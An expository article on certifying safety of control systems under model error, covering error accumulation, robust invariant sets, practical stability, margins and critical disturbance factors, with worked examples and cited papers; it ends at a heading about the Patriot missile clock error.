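# Approximate invariance: how model error accumulates when a system is certified safe again and again

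## Certifying that a system stays safe when the model is slightly wrong

A set of states is approximately invariant if a system almost stays within it. The idea belongs to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, and it comes up wherever people prove by calculation that something will stay safe. Such a proof is always about a model, and the real machine behaves a little differently from the model at every step. When the proof has to hold for thousands of steps, it matters a great deal whether those small differences fade away, add up or multiply.

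A refrigerator for medicines is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its *state* is whatever one needs to know now in order to predict what comes next, and for a simple refrigerator the inside temperature will do. The *safety limits* are 2 °C and 8 °C. The *world model* is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings about which someone proves safety. Suppose that the thermostat aims at 5 °C and that, in the model, it closes a tenth of the remaining gap every ten minutes:

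next temperature = 5 + 0.9 × (present temperature − 5)

The model takes 8 °C to 7.7 °C, 2 °C to 2.3 °C, and every temperature in between to one between 2.3 and 7.7 °C. So, according to the model, a temperature that starts within the limits never leaves them. This calculation is a *certificate*, meaning a proof or a checked condition that the system stays within its safety limits if the model is right. The range from 2 to 8 °C is an *invariant set*, which Chai and Sanfelice (2020), in *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)*, define as a set where every solution that starts inside stays inside. They list building ventilation and adaptive cruise control in cars among the applications.

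Invariance is attractive because a check of one step covers every later step. If the engineer checks that no state in the set can leave it in ten minutes, the state will still be in the set after ten minutes, so the same check covers the next ten minutes, and so on forever. If the model is slightly wrong, the real state may leave the set, and the check no longer covers the next step.

One repair is to require a *robust invariant set*, which the system never leaves under any disturbance within a stated bound. Bernstein, Bouman and Le Boudec (2016), in *Real-Time Minimization of Average Error in the Presence of Uncertainty*, call a set Ω robustly invariant when f(Ω, w) lies inside Ω for every possible w, where f(s, w) is the next state from s under disturbance w. If the real refrigerator differs from the model by up to 0.01 °C per step, its temperature ten minutes after standing at 8 °C is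 at most 7.71 °C. The range from 2 to 8 °C is robustly invariant, so the step-by-step argument still holds. But the refrigerator is an easy case, since the thermostat's correction toward the inside of the range is much larger than the error that could move the temperature out of it.

### How the error grows from step to step

The *model error* ε bounds the distance between the predicted and real states after one step from the same starting state. To predict several steps ahead, the model takes its output from each step as its input for the next. The distance between the predicted and real states after k steps is e(k).

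Two things separate prediction and reality at step k + 1. The model is wrong by up to ε about where its own predicted state would really go. Besides that, the predicted state was already e(k) away from the real one, and the real dynamics may stretch this distance. The *amplification factor* L is the most by which one step can multiply an existing difference between two states (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant). Adding the two contributions gives

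e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

If the prediction starts from the true state, e(0) = 0, and the steps unroll as e(1) ≤ ε, then e(2) ≤ ε + Lε, then e(3) ≤ ε + Lε + L²ε. This is a geometric sum, with the closed form

e(k) ≤ ε·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) if L ≠ 1, and e(k) ≤ k·ε if L = 1

A prediction that starts from a slightly wrong state carries the extra term Lᵏ·e(0), which *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) includes in its proof by induction. The same derivation appears in several recent papers on machine-learned models of physical systems. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds the condition that the bound ε must hold on all the states and actions that the predictions visit. If a predicted path enters a region where nobody has bounded the error, the recursion no longer applies.

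Everything now depends on L. With ε = 0.01, the worst case looks like this:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.1 | 1 | about 1,378 |

For L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the prediction runs, because each step removes a tenth of the old error and adds at most 0.01, and at 0.1 these amounts are equal. In general, the bound for L < 1 is ε/(1 − L). The refrigerator is a system of this kind. For L = 1, old errors neither shrink nor grow, so they add up. The estimated level of a water tank drifts in this way when it is computed from a slightly wrong inflow. L = 1.1 describes systems that move away from their balance point, such as a broomstick standing on a fingertip.

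The three regimes also differ in how much a better model helps. If ε is halved to 0.005, the ceiling for L = 0.9 falls from 0.1 to 0.05. For L = 1, the bound reaches 1 at step 200 instead of step 100, but for L = 1.1 it reaches 1 at step 32 instead of step 26. *SJEPA* (2026), a paper on learning compact formulas for a system's behaviour, concludes that accuracy over one step does not imply accurate prediction over many. *SJEPA* also concedes that finding a compact law does not guarantee an L below 1, and calls for long predictions to be tested separately.

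The bound describes the worst case. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) derives an exact formula for the error, as a sum in which the remaining steps of the learned model transform each one-step error. The terms have directions, so they can cancel as well as reinforce each other. At L = 1, errors that alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 never add up to more than 0.01, and errors with independent random signs would typically add up to about 0.1 after 100 steps, whereas the bound is 1. A safety certificate can't rely on this cancellation, though. If the real system follows the rule x⁺ = L·x + 0.01 (x⁺ is the next value of x) and the model leaves out the 0.01, the error equals the bound at every step. Constant bias of this kind is also about the most common form of model error.

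The value of L is itself uncertain, because in the derivation it belongs to the real system, which nobody knows exactly. One can instead use the model's own amplification factor, as *SJEPA* does, but then ε has to bound the error at the states the real system visits, not the predicted ones. With a learned model, even that factor is often an estimate. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, for example, measures how differences grow over several steps and offers the result as a practical monitor, explicitly not as a certified constant.

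### Three meanings of "approximately invariant"

A set that is invariant according to the model may not be invariant in reality. People then say that it is "approximately" invariant, and they mean at least three things by it:

- *Small overstep*: from any state in the set, the next state is at most ε outside it.
- *Bounded overstep*: a trajectory that starts in the set stays for ever inside a slightly larger set.
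- *Rare exit*: the probability of leaving the set in one step is at most ε.

If the model's next state is in the set and the real next state is within ε of the model's, the real state is at most ε outside the set. A bound on model error therefore limits how far the system can leave the set in one step. It does not imply that this distance stays bounded over many steps, which safety requires.

Suppose a quantity x should stay between 0 and 1. In the model, x never changes (x⁺ = x), so the interval [0, 1] is exactly invariant. In reality, x rises by 0.01 at each step (x⁺ = x + 0.01). From any state in the interval, one step can overshoot 1 by at most 0.01. But a trajectory that starts at 0 leaves the interval after 101 steps, and every other trajectory that starts in the interval leaves sooner. None returns, and after 1,000 steps they have all reached 10 or more, so a slightly larger interval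 wouldn't contain them either. The one-step bound covers only states in [0, 1], so it no longer applies once x exceeds 1.

A small overstep in one step implies a bounded overstep over many steps if the system is contracting, meaning that L is below 1 both inside and outside the set. Let d(k) be the distance of the real state from the set after k steps, and compare the state with the nearest point of the set. One step shrinks the distance between the two to at most L·d(k) and carries the nearest point at most ε outside the set. So d(k+1) ≤ L·d(k) + ε, which is the error recursion with a different distance, and the overstep never exceeds ε/(1 − L). This bound gives the size of the larger set. Robot safety filters get an enlarged set from a different requirement, a barrier condition. If L is 1 or more, bounding the overstep requires another argument.

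A related kind of approximation arises in computing invariant sets, whose exact shapes can be very complicated. *Invariance in Constrained Switching* (2017), which studies systems that switch between several laws of motion, constructs simpler sets that contain the smallest invariant set and exceed it by no more than a chosen ε. These sets are exactly invariant, and only their size is approximate. The paper's approximations from inside, by contrast, are not invariant unless they equal the smallest set. So shrinking a safe set slightly, though it seems cautious, can destroy the invariance that made it safe.

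In a rare-exit guarantee, ε is a probability rather than a distance. *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) uses this kind of guarantee for systems without any model, by sampling starting states at random and observing where they go. A set is almost invariant if the states from which the system leaves it in one step have total probability at most ε. This definition does not limit how far outside the set the system ends up, and the chance of leaving at some point can become large over many steps. If the chance of leaving is 1% at every step, regardless of what went before, the chance of still being inside after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

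Even that figure depends on too strong an assumption, because the definition counts starting states, and the states a trajectory visits are not drawn at random. Suppose the system sends every x from 0 to 0.99 to the single point 0.995, and every x above 0.99 to 2. Only 1% of the interval [0, 1] leaves in one step, but everything has left after two. The definition of almost-invariant sets in the mathematics of dynamical systems excludes this case. *Coherent sets for nonautonomous dynamical systems* (2009) requires a probability distribution that the motion preserves, so that a state drawn from it has the same distribution one step later. The probability of having left by step k is then at most k·ε, which is accumulation of the L = 1 type. This definition would still be awkward in a safety case, because over a stretch of continuous time, a trajectory that leaves the set and returns before the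 end does not count as having left, whereas in a vaccine refrigerator even a temporary departure from the safe temperature range is a failure.

### Practical stability

Suppose the refrigerator has a leaking door seal that the model leaves out, and the leak warms it by 0.01 °C every ten minutes. The gap to the target then follows gap⁺ = 0.9 × gap + 0.01. The temperature converges to 5.1 °C instead of the 5 °C the model predicts, because at 5.1 °C the thermostat removes exactly as much heat per step as the seal lets in. This difference is too small to matter for a refrigerator.

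This is called *practical stability*. The system converges to a neighbourhood of the target, whose size depends on the error, instead of to the target itself. The mathematicians Joseph LaSalle and Solomon Lefschetz introduced the term in a 1961 monograph. They were unhappy with Lyapunov's classical notion of stability, under which a system that starts close enough to its target stays as close to it as one likes. *Practical Stability and Lyapunov Functions* repeats their example of an aircraft that oscillates around a mathematically unstable path and still flies acceptably. In a 1964 talk, *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, LaSalle described the problem an engineer faces. The system has to get from a given set of initial conditions to a set of acceptable end states within a given time, and the engineer needs to know how large the disturbances can be if it is still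 to arrive. He thought practical answers to such questions were far more important than optimal control laws.

Later papers use "practical stability" in different senses. *Reactive Gait Composition with Stability* (2023), a paper on walking robots, stays close to LaSalle and Lefschetz and treats it as boundedness: trajectories that start in one set remain in another, which the designer fixes in advance as the region of safe operation. Practical stability in this sense neither implies Lyapunov stability nor follows from it. *Practical stability in dynamical systems* (2000) considers an equilibrium under a permanent perturbation of size at most δ, which is a fair description of model error. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses the phrase practical stability "with precision ε′" for trajectories that end up within ε′ of the target.

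That precision is the version we can bound with the error recursion. If the model contracts towards its target by a factor L below 1 and reality deviates from the model by at most ε per step, the distance to the target obeys the same inequality as the prediction error, so in the long run it is at most ε/(1 − L). For the refrigerator, this bound is 0.1 °C. The range from 4.9 to 5.1 °C is also the smallest interval that is robustly invariant under errors of up to 0.01 °C in either direction. Whether this is precise enough depends on the limits. A deviation of 0.1 °C is harmless when the nearest limit is 3 °C away, but too large for a device that has to hold its temperature to a hundredth of a degree.

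A similar error bound can hold for systems with many variables, with an added constant c. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) studies linear systems whose coefficients may vary from step to step. It assumes that the effect of a disturbance after n further steps is at most c·ρⁿ times its original size, with ρ below 1 and c at least 1. Summing over all past disturbances of size up to w shows that the states reachable from the target always stay within c·w/(1 − ρ) of it. The paper shows that, in the limit, these states form a robust invariant set contained in every other closed one. The constant c allows a disturbance to grow for a while before it dies away, so a system can have a one-step factor L above 1 and still keep its errors bounded. A verdict based on L alone may therefore be too pessimistic.

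### Margins and tightened sets

Because the real state may differ from the predicted one, a certificate can require the prediction to stay some distance inside the safety limit. This distance is the *margin*, and it absorbs model error. The *tightened set* is the part of the safe set that lies at least the margin away from every limit. With a margin of 0.01 °C, the refrigerator's predicted temperature must lie between 2.01 and 7.99 °C, which keeps the real temperature between 2 and 8 °C as long as the prediction is off by at most 0.01 °C.

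Tightening uses the same bound on how far a system can overstep a set. If the system may stray by 0.1 beyond a set, one can either accept the larger set or start with a set that is smaller by 0.1, so that the system stays within the original limits. But the smaller set must itself have the required property, as the failure of approximations from inside shows.

The margin at each predicted step must be at least as large as the error that can have built up by then, which the closed form gives. At L = 0.9, a margin of 0.1 °C covers every future step and shrinks the refrigerator's range to 2.1–7.9 °C. At L = 1, certifying the hundredth predicted step requires a margin of 1 °C, which would leave 3–7 °C. At L = 1.1, the required margin passes 3 °C, half the width of the range, at the 37th predicted step, and the tightened set is empty.

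### Starting from a measurement or from a prediction

These margins apply when each prediction builds on the previous one, but many systems can measure their actual state between predictions. A refrigerator's controller, for example, can read a thermometer every ten minutes and certify only the next ten. The error then starts again from zero each time, and the margin needed is ε, whatever the value of L. If the thermometer is itself wrong by up to m, the margin becomes L·m + ε. With m = 0.05, L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.065 at both the first step and the thousandth. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) also attributes the amplification to feeding predictions back into the model, rather than to ε itself. Its remedy is to train a model that predicts the state K steps ahead directly. This gives a better bound if the direct forecast's error is smaller than the accumulated one, which for L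 = 1.1, ε = 0.01 and 50 steps means an error below 11.6. For L below 1, the accumulated error is modest, and the paper leaves the advantage of direct prediction to be shown by experiment.

Suppose the creeping quantity x starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1. In the model x is constant, but in reality it rises by 0.01 per step. Consider three certifiers for this system. The first never measures x and bases each certificate on the last predicted state, with a margin of 0.01. The predicted state is always 0.5, so every certificate passes, even after x leaves the interval at step 51.

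The next certifier also takes no measurements, but it lets the margin grow as k·ε. It stops issuing certificates after step 50, when the margin covers the whole distance from 0.5 to 1. None of its certificates was false. It would have stopped at the same step even if x had never moved, because the margin has to allow for the worst possible drift.

The last one measures x before each certificate, so it uses the actual past drift instead of the possible drift and keeps the margin at 0.01. At step 49 the reading is 0.99 and the certificate correctly passes, because x moves only to 1.00. At step 50 the reading is 1.00 and the certificate fails, one step before x would leave the safe set. If x had not moved, the certificates would have kept passing indefinitely.

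However, measuring x only gives the last certifier a timely warning, which changes nothing if no action can move x downward. So a long run of certificates from measured states also needs an available correction at every step, which the thermostat supplies in the refrigerator.

Bernstein and colleagues show that a correction can keep accumulated error bounded even at L = 1, where it would otherwise grow without limit. They consider an electrical grid in which a central controller sends power requests to local devices, at intervals on the order of 100 milliseconds, and the devices can follow the requests only roughly. Suppose that a heater is either off (0) or on (1) and the controller keeps requesting 0.4. The nearest setting is 0, so a heater that responds only to the current request stays off and falls 0.4 further behind each time, reaching a shortfall of 40 after 100 rounds. The method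 they analyse keeps a running total of the shortfall, adds it to the new request, and then picks the nearest setting. The heater goes off, on, off, on, off, and after these five rounds it has delivered exactly the 2 units requested. The running total always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, an interval that is a robust invariant set for the accumulated error.

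## Small linear systems: the model error at which the safe set vanishes

Measuring the state before each certificate keeps the margin at ε, but it doesn't ensure that there will always be another certificate. To run indefinitely, the system needs a set of states from which the model always predicts a next state some distance inside the set. The refrigerator's permitted temperatures form such a set. From any of them, the model predicts a next temperature at least 0.3 °C inside the limits, so a model error of up to 0.3 °C per step can't carry the real temperature past them.

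The same reasoning works for any system. Let S be a set of states, and suppose that from every state in S, the real next state lies within ε of the model's next state. If the model maps S into S tightened by ε, a real system that starts in S never leaves it.

To prove this, suppose the true state is in S at step k. The model's next state then lies at least ε inside S, and the true next state is within ε of the model's, so the true next state is in S too. The same argument applies at every later step.

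Neither the number of steps nor the amplification factor L appears in this proof, because each step starts from the true state, which already includes the effects of all earlier errors. The check covers all of S, so it doesn't matter where in S those errors have put the system.

An uncontrolled system needs no sensor for this, because it always evolves from its actual state. A controller needs a measurement of the state, because the right action at one end of S may be wrong at the other.

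If we know only the size of the error, no weaker test can guarantee that the real system stays in S. If the model sends even one state of S to a point less than ε from the edge of S, some permitted error carries the real system out. So looking for S is the same as looking for a robust invariant set of the model with an added disturbance d of size at most ε, and what control theorists have proved about disturbances also applies to model error. We still need to determine whether such a set exists.

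### A safe set that vanishes all at once

Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon (2016), in *How scaling of the disturbance set affects robust positively invariant sets*, give an example that one can work out by hand. A single quantity x must stay between −2 and 2, and it follows

x⁺ = 0.5x + d, with |d| ≤ α

The model halves x at every step, and d is what the model leaves out. From x = 2, the model's next state is 1 and the real system's next state is at most 1 + α. The whole interval from −2 to 2 is therefore robustly invariant if α is at most 1.

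At α = 1.01, the state can leave the full interval by moving from 2 to 2.01. No smaller interval from −r to r works either, because the state can move from r to 0.5r + 1.01, which exceeds r unless r is at least 2.02. Smaller intervals fail by a wider margin, since the pull back toward zero is half the distance from zero and weakens as the interval shrinks, while the error stays the same size. Sets of other shapes also fail, because a constant error of 1.01 drives every starting state toward 2.02 and so past the limit of 2.

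Safety for a limited number of steps is still possible, and one finds the safe starting states by calculating backwards. A state is safe for one step if 0.5|x| + 1.01 ≤ 2, which means |x| ≤ 1.98. It is safe for two steps if it lands within 1.98 of zero whatever the error, which means |x| ≤ 1.94. Continuing in this way gives:

| Steps covered | Safe starting states |
|---|---|
| 0 | within 2 of zero |
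| 1 | within 1.98 |
| 2 | within 1.94 |
| 3 | within 1.86 |
| 4 | within 1.70 |
| 5 | within 1.38 |
| 6 | within 0.74 |
| 7 | none |

The half-width after k steps is 2.02 − 0.02 × 2ᵏ. Contraction shrinks errors forward in time, but the backward calculation doubles the initial shortfall of 0.02 at each step. In general, no safe starting state remains once k exceeds log₂(α/(α − 1)). That allows 3 steps at α = 1.1, 6 at 1.01, 13 at 1.0001 and 19 at 1.000001. No starting state is safe for a thousand steps, whether α exceeds the threshold by 1% or by a millionth.

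The violation is tiny, however. Starting from zero with an error of +1.01 at every step, x reaches 1.988 after six steps and 2.004 after seven, and it never exceeds 2.02. The empty set means that no state is guaranteed to stay within the limit of 2 forever. If the limit were 2.02, the whole interval would be invariant again.

### The critical disturbance factor

The threshold at α = 1 is an instance of a theorem by Schulze Darup and colleagues, who consider linear systems with any number of variables and multiply an assumed set of disturbances by a factor α. The theorem requires the system to be stable, meaning that it returns to its target when there are no disturbances. The state limits and the disturbance set must both be bounded and convex, with zero strictly inside. Then there is exactly one number α\*, the *critical disturbance factor*, such that a non-empty robust invariant set exists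 within the limits when α is at most α\*, and none exists when α is larger. They call the existence of this threshold unsurprising, since earlier papers had found it in particular examples. Their paper adds a description of how the sets behave near the threshold and an efficient way to compute it.

The proof compares two sets. The smallest robust invariant set consists of the states that disturbances can drive the system to from its target. The largest is the union of all robust invariant sets within the limits. In a stable system the influence of the starting state dies away, so from any starting point the disturbances can eventually drive the system arbitrarily close to any state in the smallest set. If the smallest set extends beyond the limits, no starting point is safe forever, and the largest set is empty. Because the system is linear, scaling the disturbances scales the smallest set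 by the same factor, so the critical factor is how much the smallest set can be scaled up before it exceeds the limits.

This also explains why the collapse is so abrupt. The smallest set grows as α rises toward α\*, so it is biggest just before it disappears. The largest set shrinks or stays the same, but it still touches the limits at every α up to α\*. Both sets change continuously with α except at α\*, where they go from non-empty to empty. The paper says this happens "without warning".

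For some systems that description is too strong. One of the paper's examples has two variables, each limited to ±2, which follow x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + d and x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂. Its critical factor is also 1. But when x₁ = 0, the largest safe value of x₂ is about 0.36 at α = 0.5, 0.09 at α = 0.9 and 0.012 at α = 0.99. At α = 1 only the line x₂ = 0 is left, and a system that starts at x₂ = 0.001 can violate the limits after 11 steps. Plots of this set for several values of α would show it getting thinner but still reaching the limits at both ends. In another two-variable example, the largest safe set still covers five ninths of the permitted square at the critical factor of 2/3, but it is empty immediately above that factor. So the size of a safe set doesn't reliably indicate how close it is to vanishing.

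Schulze Darup and colleagues therefore suggest α\* itself as a measure of robustness. Engineers usually estimate the disturbance bounds and don't know them precisely. If α\* is below 1, the calculation with the estimated bounds returns an empty set and the problem is obvious. If α\* is 1.001, the calculation returns a perfectly good-looking set. The authors computed the factor for eleven small systems, ten from earlier publications and one of their own:

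| System | State variables | Critical disturbance factor | Origin of the decisive state limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | chosen to make the factor 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.000 | invented for illustration |
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | earlier publication |
| 4 | 2 | 0.857 | axis range of a published plot |
| 5 | 2 | 0.300 | earlier publication |
| 6 | 2 | 1.345 | axis range of a published plot |
| 7 | 2 | 1.058 | axis range of a published plot |
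| 8 | 2 | 3.36 | earlier publication |
| 9 | 2 | 1.500 | earlier publication |
| 10 | 2 | 1.0076 | earlier publication |
| 11 | 3 | 1.110 | earlier publication |

Systems 3, 4 and 5 have no robust invariant set under the disturbances assumed for them. System 8 would still have one if its disturbances were more than three times as large as assumed. In system 10, increasing the disturbances by less than 1% empties the set, and the authors doubt that such a set is of any practical use. The earlier publication had already reported 0.7541 as the largest allowable disturbance, and the authors used that number as the assumed disturbance, so the factor close to 1 only confirms the earlier result. The values for systems 4, 6 and 7 depend on limits that the authors had to supply because the original publications gave none. The table therefore shows that factors close to 1 occur, but not how common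 they are in practice.

Computing α\* directly would require the smallest invariant set, which usually takes infinitely many steps to construct. The algorithm stops after finitely many steps and bounds the effect of the rest. For x⁺ = 0.5x + d it uses 14 steps, in which disturbances of size 1 can move the state to 1.99988. Since 2/1.99988 is about 1.00006, α\* can't be larger than that. The remaining steps increase the reachable distance by less than 0.01%, so dividing this upper bound by 1.0001 gives a lower bound of 0.99996. With more variables, the algorithm needs only the distance the reachable states extend toward each limit. If the limits and disturbance sets have flat sides, linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, can compute these distances.

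### Control authority against model error

So far the system's behaviour has been fixed. A controller that can choose its action changes the picture, and it also makes it possible to keep an unstable system safe. Consider

x⁺ = 1.1x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 0.5, |d| ≤ ε and |x| ≤ 2

Without control, the distance from zero grows by 10% at each step. The controller measures x and then chooses u without knowing the error d that will follow.

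Suppose the controller is to keep x between −r and r. The hardest case is x = r, where the controller pushes inward with its full strength of 0.5. The worst next state is then 1.1r − 0.5 + ε, and this is at most r if 0.1r + ε ≤ 0.5. The left side adds up what drives the state outward, namely the system's own growth and the model error. The right side is the *control authority*, the strongest correction available. So the largest invariant interval has a half-width of

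min(2, (0.5 − ε)/0.1)

Up to ε = 0.3, the whole interval from −2 to 2 is safe. Beyond that, every additional 0.01 of model error reduces the half-width by 0.1, so it falls to 1.5 at ε = 0.35, 1 at ε = 0.4 and 0.5 at ε = 0.45. Unlike in the stable example, retreating to a smaller interval helps, because the outward growth of 0.1r shrinks closer to zero while the available correction stays at 0.5.

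The safe interval can't shrink gradually to zero. Even if the controller aims at zero, the error can leave the state up to ε away, so no invariant interval can have a half-width below ε. One step later the system multiplies that deviation by 1.1, and the controller must be able to cancel all of it before the next error arrives. This requires 1.1ε ≤ 0.5, so ε can be at most about 0.4545. At that value the safe interval still has a half-width of 0.4545, and above it no safe interval exists. This set therefore also vanishes abruptly, but only after losing more than three quarters of its width, which an engineer can notice.

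A non-empty tightened set doesn't guarantee that the system can be kept safe. At ε = 0.46, removing a margin of 0.46 from both ends of the permitted interval leaves −1.54 to 1.54, yet no invariant set exists. Many states can be certified safe for one step, but the next state may not be. Starting from zero, the best controller can keep the state within the limit for 35 steps under the worst errors. At step 36 the state passes 2, and if the errors persist it moves away ever faster. A slightly wider limit would add only a few steps, whereas in the stable example an extra 0.02 restored the guarantee. Predictive controllers, whose margins grow along the plan, and poorly modelled fish stocks can also run out of safe states.

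The safe set may also be empty because of the particular controller used. Suppose an engineer fixes the rule u = −0.25x, which uses the full authority of 0.5 at the limits. The system becomes x⁺ = 0.85x + d, a stable system of the kind that Schulze Darup and colleagues study. The whole interval is invariant up to ε = 0.3, and no part of it is invariant above that. A controller that pushes harder near zero could keep a smaller interval safe up to ε = 0.4545. A critical disturbance factor computed for a fixed control rule therefore depends on both the rule and the machine, and a low value may only mean that the rule is poor.

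Schulze Darup and colleagues prove that, for a system without disturbances, the largest set in which a controller can keep the system changes continuously as the control limits are scaled, with no critical value. In the unstable example with ε = 0 and control limits of ±U, the half-width is min(2, 10U), which shrinks continuously to zero as U does. The theorem doesn't cover disturbances and control limits together, and when both are present the jump at 0.4545 returns.

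*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives formulas for a disturbance size above which no control rule can keep a linear system within its limits. The formulas need no numerical search apart from a few measurements of how far the sets extend in given directions. A disturbance below the computed size may still be too large for any control rule. For the unstable example here, the condition underlying the formulas rules out ten steps of safety for errors above about 0.55 and fifty steps for errors above about 0.456. As the number of steps grows, this threshold approaches 0.4545, which is the exact limit in this simple case.

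They also find that stable and unstable systems fail for different reasons. In unstable systems, the critical disturbance size depends mainly on how strongly the system amplifies deviations, while in stable ones the shapes of the permitted sets matter more. The two examples fit this pattern. The threshold of the stable system is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, so doubling the width of the permitted interval doubles the tolerable error. The threshold of the unstable system is 0.5/1.1, which doesn't depend on the limit of 2, so widening the permitted interval would not raise the tolerable error. Only a stronger control, a better model or a less unstable system would do that. Trodden and colleagues are concerned with attackers who feed false data into the control signals of a plant. For them, the same calculation gives the strength an attack needs so that the operators can't hold the plant within its limits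 even after they have detected it.

### When the calculation never finishes

With only one variable, a formula gives the half-widths above. For larger systems, the usual method is the backward calculation, which starts with all permitted states, removes those from which the controller can't be sure of staying within the limits for one step, and repeats. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the largest invariant set, but often every round removes something. In the unstable example with ε = 0.4, the half-widths run 2, 1.909, 1.826 and on toward 1, which they never reach. None of these intervals is invariant, so stopping after a thousand rounds gives a very good approximation of the safe set but no certificate.

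Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, get around this by accepting a small violation of the limits. Their algorithm compares sets that lie n rounds apart, where n is the number of state variables, and stops when the earlier set extends at most a chosen tolerance beyond the later one. They prove that it always stops. The algorithm then enlarges the last sets slightly to make up for what further rounds would have removed. The result is exactly invariant if the state and control limits are both relaxed by a small amount δ. This δ is a known multiple of the tolerance, so the user can make it as small as desired.

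With a tolerance of 0.001, the calculation for the unstable example stops at round 48 and yields an interval with a half-width of about 1.0104, where the exact answer is 1. The interval is invariant if the controller may apply up to 0.5011 instead of 0.5. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit represents. A temperature limit with a safety margin can probably be exceeded by a fifth of a percent, but a fully open valve can't open any further. Shrinking all limits by δ before starting ensures that the result satisfies the true limits.

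If the algorithm returns an empty set when run with the true limits, then no safe set exists and no control rule can enforce those limits. An empty result with shrunken limits does not prove this, because a safe set may exist in the part that was cut away.

The same paper offers a method that approaches the safe set from inside. It adds a margin ρ at each backward step, as if the disturbances were larger than they are, and stops when a step removes a strip no wider than ρ. The last set is then invariant, by nearly the same argument as in the one-step test. From any state in it, the controller can reach the previous set with ρ to spare, and the previous set is at most ρ larger. In the example, ρ = 0.001 gives a half-width of 0.9995, and the controller stays within its true limit of 0.5. This is the more useful answer for a safety certificate, but an empty result doesn't mean that there is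 no safe set, because too large a ρ can eliminate one that exists.

Both methods allow permitted regions made up of several pieces, such as the free space around obstacles. In the worst case, though, the computation needed for each round grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Rungger and Tabuada demonstrate the approach on an example with only two state variables, which doesn't show that it would work for a system with dozens.

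### Uncertain coefficients and errors that depend on the state

A model can also be wrong about its coefficients, so that the size of the error changes with the state. Suppose the stable example becomes x⁺ = a·x + d, where a can take any value between 0.4 and 0.6 and can change at every step. In the worst case, a stays at 0.6 and d at α, and x approaches α/0.4 = 2.5α. To keep x within 2, the disturbance bound α can be at most 0.8, compared with 1 when a is known to be 0.5.

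*Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (Dey and Bhasin, 2024) proves the general condition for systems with several variables and a fixed control rule that stabilises every permitted version of the system. A non-empty robust invariant set exists if and only if the smallest one fits within the limits on both state and control. The criterion is the same for a known system, but uncertain coefficients make the smallest set harder to handle because it can have dents and holes. The paper shows that these can be filled in before checking if the limits form a convex set, since the filled-in set then fits exactly when the original does.

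They recommend checking this condition before computing the largest set, to avoid spending a lot of effort on a set that may turn out to be empty. If the largest set exists and the smallest set leaves some room to the limits, their backward calculation ends after finitely many rounds. Without pruning, each round would multiply the number of inequalities by the number of extreme versions of the system, so the algorithm keeps only inequalities that exclude points the others allow. Their example has two variables, three extreme versions, disturbances of up to 2 and limits of 100. Two rounds are enough, a third confirms that nothing changes, and ten inequalities describe the result.

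*The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* extends the condition to arbitrary bounded disturbances and to limits that need not be convex. It also shows that three common versions of the backward calculation, which researchers had mostly studied separately, produce the same set in each round, though their computing times differ considerably. The calculation provably ends if some round leaves a bounded set and some closed invariant set lies inside the limits with a margin. At a critical disturbance factor there is no such margin, so the calculation may run forever.

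One can also treat wrong coefficients as an ordinary disturbance, bounded by the largest error anywhere in the permitted range. This is simple, but it can miss a safe set that exists. Suppose that in the unstable example the model error is at most a quarter of |x|. Over the permitted range it can be as large as 0.5, which exceeds 0.4545, so a calculation with this fixed bound finds no safe set. But the error only gets that large at the limits of the range. At x = r the worst next state is 1.1r − 0.5 + 0.25r, which is at most r as long as r is no more than about 1.43, so the interval from −1.43 to 1.43 is safe.

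Schaich and Cannon, in *Robust positively invariant sets for state dependent and scaled disturbances*, show the same effect for a steel ball that an electromagnet holds in the air. The magnetic force varies nonlinearly with distance, and their model uses a linear approximation around 50 mm, which gets worse as the ball moves away from that point. When they let the error bound vary with the ball's position and speed and with the current, the calculation finished after three rounds with a usable safe set. With a fixed bound, the permitted range of the current would have to be about 2.8 times as wide to certify the same states. However, they estimated the error bound from 25 sampled points, and as they acknowledge, sampling can only underestimate the true range of errors. More samples would reduce the underestimate, but a strict guarantee would need a proven bound.

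Their paper also treats the scaling of the disturbances as an extra variable, so one calculation gives the safe sets for all scalings. An engineer can then specify a set of states that must remain safe and read off how much disturbance the system tolerates. In a two-variable example where the required states form a square, the system tolerates about 7.3 times the assumed disturbances.

Such a factor enlarges the disturbances equally in all directions, which can exclude disturbances the system would tolerate. Suppose two independent quantities, both with limits of ±2, follow x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + d₁ and x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + d₂. The slower one tolerates errors of only 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, so a bound shared by both errors must be 0.2, although the faster one could tolerate 1. Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon (2023), in *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets*, compute the tolerable disturbances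 without fixing their shape in advance. They look for a disturbance set whose effects fill as much of the permitted region as possible without leaving it. Since the exact set of effects usually can't be computed, they replace it with a slightly larger one, whose excess the user chooses, so the approximation is still safe. One application is a plant in which several controllers each control one part and treat the influence of the neighbouring parts as a disturbance. A part that tolerates more disturbance allows its neighbours to move more freely.

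## The Patriot missile battery at Dhahran: a clock error that was never corrected

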